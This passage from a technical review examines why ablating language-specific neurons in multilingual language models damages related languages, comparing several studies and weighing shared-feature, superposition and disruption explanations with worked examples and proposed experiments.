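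"Pure" means only that the procedure removes the associated language's neurons, so a "pure" Danish culture neuron could still be a German language neuron. It could also respond to Danish words that are common in proverbs and stories but rare on Wikipedia, which Namazifard and Galke used to select the language neurons.

English, German and Danish are all Germanic languages written in the Latin alphabet, so this is a fairer test of spillover than CRANE's three languages, though a weaker one than French with Spanish or Swedish with Danish. The neuron sets also seem to overlap little. Namazifard and Galke aimed to select 1% of neurons, and they attribute the slight difference between that figure and the total over all languages to neurons that belong to more than one language. In LLaMA-2 70B, by comparison, the total over seven languages was about 1.5 times the number of neurons selected. Since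 Namazifard and Galke's sets seem to share so few neurons, we would expect low spillover if shared neurons cause it.

The number of ablated neurons may have contributed in one model. The paper reports 100,352 neurons in Qwen2.5-7B, and the experiment used 1,004 of them. That total is 28 layers times 3,584, the width of the vector passed between layers, but each feed-forward layer has 18,944 neurons. The experiment therefore ablated about 0.2% of the feed-forward neurons across all six languages, instead of the intended 1%.

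### Comparing the studies

The studies differ in most of the respects that could affect spillover. The shares of neurons below are calculated from the published counts.

| Study | Closest relatives tested | Neurons ablated per language | Measure | Damage to other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues, LLaMA-2 70B | French and Spanish | About 0.2% | Grades for written answers | Nearly as large as the damage to the target for French and Spanish |
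| Zhang and colleagues | French and Spanish | About 0.6% | Perplexity and accuracy in maths | Not significant, by their account |
| Le and Li | None | Set by a threshold | Multiple-choice accuracy and grades | Large in the original model, smaller in the chat model |
| Namazifard and Galke, Llama-3.1-8B | English, German and Danish | About 0.2% | Perplexity on cultural texts | Minimal |

Zhang and colleagues ablated a larger share of neurons than Tang and colleagues, which should have caused more spillover, yet they report less. The number of neurons therefore doesn't explain the disagreement. The choice of languages explains more of it. The culture study included three Germanic languages but no pair as close as French and Spanish, and adding or removing a related language also changes which neurons LAPE selects. But the maths study included French with Spanish and Chinese with Japanese, so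 a lack of related languages can't explain its result.

Part of the conflict comes from how the studies summarise their results. A claim that other languages are largely unharmed describes them as a group, while spillover between related languages may affect only one cell in a row of ten. Heat maps of raw perplexity changes can also make that cell hard to see, whereas the French–Spanish finding in LLaMA-2 is clearest in the grades. Log perplexity ratios for French and Spanish in the maths models would show whether the studies disagree.

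Neuron sharing accounts for several of the results, including the low spillover between culture neurons and the wide damage from the programming-language and transfer-neuron ablations. It may not account for all spillover, because in the sparse autoencoder experiment on Llama 3.2 1B, suppressing features assigned to Spanish alone still harmed Portuguese, and much more than it harmed French. But a unit usually counts as "exclusive" in these studies if it falls below a threshold for the second language, so ablating it can still remove something that language uses.

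A more decisive experiment would ablate the neurons that only French and Spanish share and, in a separate run, an equal number of French neurons that rarely fire on Spanish. The two sets would be matched for how much their ablation harms French. If ablating the first set harmed Spanish and ablating the second did not, the shared neurons would be the cause. If both ablations harmed Spanish equally, the cause would have to lie elsewhere, perhaps in later layers that depend on the output of the French neurons.

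## Three explanations of the spillover and what each predicts

Even if ablating the neurons that French and Spanish share caused all of the spillover between them, it would still be unclear what those neurons do. A neuron can serve two languages because the languages have something in common, or because the model has stored two unrelated things in it. If ablating neurons outside the shared set also damages the other language, a third explanation is needed.

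### Shared features, superposition and disruption

On the shared-feature account, a neuron responds to a single feature that occurs in both languages. The feature could be a character, such as 学 ("study"), which Simplified Chinese and Japanese both use; a suffix, such as French *-ment* and Spanish *-mente*, which both turn adjectives into adverbs; or a grammatical pattern, such as putting most adjectives after the noun. Ablating the neuron removes its response to that feature, so the model gets worse at both languages.

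On the superposition account, the neuron carries unrelated features of the two languages. For example, it might respond to the shortened article *l'* in French and to the opening question mark *¿* in Spanish. Mondal and colleagues similarly suggest that their interventions failed to improve task performance because neurons are polysemantic, but they did not test this.

On the disruption account, ablating neurons that the selection rule did not assign to Spanish still harms the model's Spanish because it changes the input to later layers.

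All three explanations could be true of different neurons in the same set of French-specific neurons. But only the shared-feature account directly explains why ablation would do more damage to languages that are related to French or share its script.

### A first-order estimate of the damage

How much harm an ablation does to a language depends on how active the neurons are and on how much the model's predictions depend on them. Suppose neuron i has activation aᵢ on some token. Let gᵢ be the gradient of the text's total loss with respect to that activation, meaning the rate at which the loss rises as the activation rises. Setting the neuron to zero changes its activation by −aᵢ. If the loss follows a straight line over that range, it changes by −aᵢgᵢ. Averaging over the tokens of language k and adding up the ablated neurons gives

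ΔLₖ ≈ −Σᵢ Eₖ[aᵢ gᵢ]

where Eₖ is the average over tokens in language k. ΔLₖ is the rise in average loss per token, so if the neurons are those of language A, it estimates D(A→k), the log perplexity ratio used to measure spillover.

*Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference* (Molchanov, Tyree and colleagues, 2016) used this approximation to decide which parts of an image-recognition network to delete. *Importance-based Neuron Allocation for Multilingual Neural Machine Translation* (2021) applied it separately to each language pair in a translation model. The approximation takes little compute because one backward pass, which computes the gradients, covers every neuron.

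The table shows the estimate for four imaginary neurons on Portuguese text. For simplicity, each has the same activation and gradient whenever it fires, and an activation of zero otherwise.

| Neuron | Share of tokens on which it fires | Activation | Gradient | Estimated damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 60% | 1.0 | −0.01 | 0.006 |
| Q | 60% | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| R | 60% | 1.0 | +0.01 | −0.006 |
| S | 5% | 2.0 | −0.10 | 0.010 |

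P, Q and R fire equally often, so LAPE can't distinguish them. Ablating P worsens the model's predictions in Portuguese, ablating Q has no effect, and ablating R slightly improves them. S fires too rarely for LAPE to assign it to Portuguese, yet ablating it worsens the predictions most. Ablating a neuron has an effect only if the neuron is active and its activity matters to the predictions, so overlap in firing alone can't predict the size or sign of the spillover. This may be why ablating the neurons LAPE selected hardly affected accuracy in Le and Li's experiment.

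In a gated layer, a neuron with a positive gate can push the output in either direction, because the gate multiplies a value that can be positive or negative. The same neuron can therefore help on some tokens and hinder on others, and these effects may cancel in the average.

The estimate also limits which neurons can cause disruption. If a neuron's activation is exactly zero on every Spanish token, setting it to zero changes nothing. Disruption therefore requires neurons like S, which are active below the threshold, or neurons whose idle value isn't zero. Idle gates in these models are usually slightly negative, so zeroing a large set of neurons makes many small changes at once. If 1,000 neurons each change by 0.1 and their output vectors have length one, the combined shift is about 3 when the vectors point in random directions but 100 when they all point the same way.

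Replacing each activation aᵢ with a nonzero value rᵢ changes the estimate to Σᵢ Eₖ[(rᵢ − aᵢ)gᵢ]. A neuron that is inactive on Spanish can then damage performance on Spanish, because the replacement activates it.

### When the estimate fails

Molchanov and colleagues point out that in a trained network the average of aᵢgᵢ tends towards zero. For feed-forward neurons, this is because shrinking a neuron's activation has the same effect as shrinking its output weights. If smaller weights lowered the average loss on the training data, further training would have shrunk them. By the end of training, a neuron's first-order benefits and harms should therefore roughly cancel.

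This applies to the training data as a whole, not to each language separately. LLaMA-2 was trained on over 500 times as much English as French. If removing a neuron raised the French loss by 0.5 to first order, a drop of about 0.0009 in the English loss would balance it. The estimate can therefore be large for French but should be close to zero for English. This may be one reason English is so hard to damage in many of these experiments.

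Any damage the estimate misses comes from curvature. The next term in the expansion is

½ Σᵢ Σⱼ Eₖ[aᵢ aⱼ Hᵢⱼ]

where Hᵢⱼ measures how much the gradient for neuron i changes as the activation of neuron j changes. The first-order estimate simply adds up the neurons' separate effects, while this term covers their interactions. A set of 1,000 neurons contains about half a million pairs.

The estimate can fail badly when neurons are redundant. Suppose two French neurons each have an activation of 1. There is no extra loss on French as long as their activations add up to at least 1, but the extra loss rises to 1 as the total falls from 1 to zero. With both neurons on, the total is 2 and both gradients are zero, so the estimate predicts no damage from any ablation. Removing either neuron alone does no harm, but removing both raises the loss by 1. Deng and colleagues found that ablating two French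 features together did more damage than the sum of their separate effects, and the estimate would also miss that excess.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, studied the error of this approximation when one component of a model is changed at a time. Most of the error came from how later layers responded, not from the curvature of the component's own activation function. The curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times the local curvature, and the two were almost uncorrelated. They recommend comparing the size of the second-order term with the first-order estimate. If the two are about equal, the true effect could be much larger or smaller than the estimate, or have the opposite sign. *AtP* (2024) identifies another failure. When attention is so concentrated on one token that its gradient nearly vanishes, important components appear unimportant.

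These errors should be worse when an experiment removes hundreds of neurons at once. One remedy is to reduce the activations in steps, recalculate the gradients at each step, and add up the estimates. With enough steps, the total approaches the true damage. Disruption is hardest to estimate in a single step, because it depends on how later layers respond to unusual input.

### Why a model might pack two languages together

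The superposition account draws on Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*. They trained small networks to compress a list of features x into a shorter list h and then recover it:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each feature is zero most of the time and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The column Wᵢ is the direction that represents feature i. With fewer dimensions than features, the network can either drop some features or let their directions overlap.

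For a version without the ReLU, Elhage and colleagues show that training balances two terms:

loss ~ Σᵢ Iᵢ(1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ(Wⱼ · Wᵢ)²

Iᵢ is the importance of feature i. The first sum falls as the network represents more features, while the second grows as their directions overlap and interfere. In this version, representing more features than there are dimensions never helps. The ReLU changes this by setting negative values to zero. When one feature pushes an absent feature's output below zero, the ReLU removes the error.

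For example, a network with one neuron can represent a French feature F and a Spanish feature S by setting the neuron's activation to h = F − S. It recovers F as ReLU(h) and S as ReLU(−h).

| F | S | Neuron | Recovered F and S | Squared error | Squared error with the neuron off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 and 0 | 0 | 0.64 |
| 0 | 0.6 | −0.6 | 0 and 0.6 | 0 | 0.36 |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 and 0 | 0.72 | 1.00 |

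The neuron represents each feature perfectly when that feature occurs alone and fails only when both occur on the same token. Ablating the neuron destroys both features, so an experimenter who picked it for its response to French would also damage the model's Spanish, even though the two features have nothing in common.

The example also shows that the first-order estimate fails in the first row. The error there is at its minimum, so the gradient and the estimated damage are both zero. The true damage is 0.64, all from the second-order term.

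Sharing a neuron between features F and S reduces the error if they rarely occur together. Suppose each occurs on 10% of tokens. If the neuron represents only F, and the network always outputs the average for S, the mean error is 0.031. If the neuron represents both, the mean error is zero when they never occur together, 0.003 when they occur independently, and 0.033 when they always occur together. Elhage and colleagues trained networks of this size with different levels of sparsity and importance. As these levels changed, the networks switched abruptly between dropping a feature, giving it the whole dimension, and storing the two features in opposite directions.

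### What the toy model implies for languages

Most texts are in one language, so a feature specific to French and one specific to Chinese are rarely active on the same token and could share a neuron with little interference. Features of the same language often occur together, so they would interfere if they shared a neuron.

In one toy experiment that closely resembles this situation, Elhage and colleagues gave a network ten dimensions and two sets of ten features, with the features in each set occurring together. The network represented each set in ten perpendicular directions, so features within a set did not interfere with each other, but both sets used the same ten dimensions. If the sets were languages, each would look well organised by itself, but removing any dimension would harm both.

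Two later studies suggest that languages with little training text would be affected most. According to *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025), toy networks tend to represent frequent features better. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) describes a phase in which some features overlap while the network drops others entirely. A rare language might therefore lose some features and store others in neurons that other languages use. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) shows that interference grows as a toy network compresses more features into the same space. A small model should therefore have more spillover of this kind than a large one trained on the same text.

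But superposition alone doesn't explain why the damage follows kinship or script, since French features rarely occur together with either Spanish or Chinese ones. Superposition might even lead related languages to share fewer neurons. Words such as *la* and *de* exist in both French and Spanish, so a model reading one of them may activate features of both languages, and in the toy networks, features that occur together tend to get perpendicular directions.

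When there is no room for that, two features that usually occur together can merge. The toy network then represents their sum but not the difference between them. A shortage of space can therefore also produce a shared feature, so the two accounts are not completely distinct.

Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear which of these results apply to real networks. The toy networks only have to reproduce their input, while a language model has to compute with its features. The toy networks' hidden layers also have no activation function that would encourage features to align with individual neurons.

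### Grammar shared across languages

*Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts* (2025) provides the best evidence that models share features between languages. Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues studied Llama-3-8B, trained mostly on English, and Aya-23-8B, trained for 23 languages. For each language and each grammatical concept, such as gender, number or tense, they trained a simple classifier to detect the concept from the model's middle layer. They then trained sparse autoencoders on that layer and estimated how much each feature contributed to the classifier's answer, using activation times gradient, recalculated over ten steps.

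The study kept the 32 most influential features for each language and concept. Different languages shared up to about half of these features, measured by Jaccard similarity. One feature was among the most influential for gender in all 15 of the study's languages that mark gender. Concepts that occur in more languages, such as number, had more overlap. The two models gave similar results, so a balanced mix of training languages does not seem necessary for languages to share features.

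Brinkmann and colleagues also ablated the features. They called a feature multilingual if it was in the top 32 for at least two languages. Removing all the multilingual features for a concept reduced the average accuracy of the Llama-3 classifiers to 61%, which they describe as near chance. Removing only the quarter shared by the most languages reduced it to 64%. The classifiers relied far more on these multilingual features than on features influential in only one language.

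Some of the features also control what the model writes. In translations between English, French, German and Turkish, changing a single feature often turned a singular into a plural or the present tense into the past, and rarely affected other grammatical concepts. This is hard to explain by superposition, because changing an arbitrary mixture of unrelated features should not produce the same grammatical change in several languages.

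Features shared by the most languages can't explain spillover between particular related languages. If a feature for plural nouns works in 20 languages, LAPE would probably not select a neuron that represents it, and ablating that neuron would harm all 20. Spillover from French to Spanish requires features that serve only a few languages. Such features could exist, because Brinkmann and colleagues found that the number of languages per feature roughly follows a power law, with many features influential in only a few languages and a small number influential in nearly all. They don't report whether the languages that share such a feature are related.

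The ablations measured classifier accuracy rather than the model's loss, and some features important to a classifier had little effect on the model's output. The sparse autoencoders were trained mainly on English text, which may have favoured features that English shares with other languages. Their reconstructions preserved 81% of the model's performance on Chinese and 93% on French.

### Predictions

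The accounts differ most clearly in four kinds of experiment.

| Experiment | Shared feature | Superposition | Disruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove one SAE feature where it is active | Harms both languages | Harms one language | Harms the second language only if the feature is weakly active there |
| Romanise the second language | Spillover disappears if the feature is a character, but remains if it is grammatical | Spillover changes with no regard to similarity | Spillover depends on how fragile the model is on romanised text |
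| Ablate only shared neurons | Harms the same kinds of tokens in both languages | Harms unrelated kinds of tokens | Does little of the harm to the second language |
| Test unrelated languages | Little harm, unless they also have the feature | As much harm as to relatives, in an irregular pattern | Some harm to many languages, especially fragile ones |

Spillover can depend on how an SAE feature is removed. In the one-neuron example, the French and Spanish features point in opposite directions. Subtracting the French feature only where it is active leaves Spanish intact, but directional ablation, which Deng and colleagues used, removes both.

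In that experiment, some features ranked near the top for both French and Spanish, which fits the shared-feature account. Suppressing features assigned to Spanish alone also harmed Portuguese, but this result is more ambiguous because the harm could come from weak sharing or from disruption.

Romanisation experiments have not yet tested spillover. Many Hindi neurons depend on written form, so shared characters or spellings are a plausible cause of spillover, but features packed together by superposition could also depend on script.

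*Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* comes closest to testing shared neurons by themselves. Its method compares the full distribution of a neuron's activations, including negative values, on each pair of languages. It then splits the languages into the two groups whose distributions overlap least and assigns the neuron to the smaller group. In Llama-3.1-8B, this assigned 232 neurons to Chinese and Japanese together. Replacing their activations with the average from other languages raised the loss on Wikipedia text by 1.24 for Chinese and 0.92 for Japanese, which multiplies perplexity by about 3.5 and 2.5. Doing the same to the neurons assigned to Chinese alone raised the Chinese loss by only 0.01.

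The shared neurons are therefore enough to cause heavy damage in both languages, which is evidence against disruption as the main link between Chinese and Japanese. The grouping rule also requires a neuron's activations on Chinese and Japanese to resemble each other at least as much as they resemble those on any other language. A neuron that responds to characters found in both languages would easily meet this condition, though one with two unrelated features could also meet it by chance. The paper attributes the result to shared characters without testing which tokens the ablation affected.

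Only 129 neurons in this model were assigned to both French and Spanish and to no other language, and the paper describes the contribution of these neurons as marginal. Ablating the neurons assigned to French alone or Spanish alone substantially damaged the model's performance in that language. These results don't rule out more sharing between the two languages, because a neuron that also responds similarly to English or Indonesian would not be counted among the 129.

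The same paper gives some support to the disruption account's assumption that a neuron can matter while its gate is negative. The method found English neurons that work in the negative range and that LAPE misses. Replacing the activations of the method's English set raised the English loss by 1.47, while doing the same to LAPE's English set had no measurable effect.

Results for unrelated languages suggest that ablation has a general effect as well as a specific one. Disruption or features shared by many languages could explain the background damage to unrelated languages in LLaMA-2 70B. But disruption doesn't explain why ablating the Spanish neurons harmed French much more than ablating the Chinese or Japanese neurons did.

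### Separating shared features from superposition

The first-order estimate can't distinguish these two accounts, because it is the same for a neuron that helps both languages through one feature as for one that does so through two. Sparse autoencoders may not distinguish them either, because a large autoencoder can split a shared feature in two, which would look like superposition.

Chinese and Japanese allow a more direct test because some of their characters are the same and others are not. Simplified Chinese uses 这 and 们, which Japanese does not, and Japanese has its own syllabic signs. The experiment could run as follows:

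1. Find neurons whose ablation, one at a time, raises the loss on both Chinese and Japanese.
2. Record where each neuron is active and where ablating it raises the loss most, separating tokens with common characters from the rest.
3. At a Japanese token with a common character, replace the neuron's activation with its activation on a Chinese token with the same character.
4. Repeat the replacement with a Chinese token chosen at random, as a control.

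If a neuron represents the shared character, the damage should be concentrated around that character in both languages, and the replacement in step 3 should do much less harm than the control. If the neuron carries two unrelated features, the damage to Japanese could be as likely to affect the syllabic signs as the Chinese characters, and matching the character should not reduce the harm. The test would need sentences in which the character has a similar meaning and position, since a neuron's activation also depends on context.

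Testing for shared grammatical features would require a different match, such as pairing plurals in French sentences with plurals in their Spanish translations. If a neuron represents plurals, swapping its activation between the paired plurals should have little effect, even when the endings are spelled differently.

In a second experiment, researchers could train small models on the same French and Spanish text with feed-forward layers of different widths. Superposition arises from a shortage of neurons, so spillover caused by it should shrink as the layers get wider. Spillover from shared features should shrink less, though a wider model might learn separate French and Spanish copies of a feature that a narrower model shares between them. Adding an unrelated language, with the same amount of text, would show whether extra width reduces spillover in general or only between related languages.
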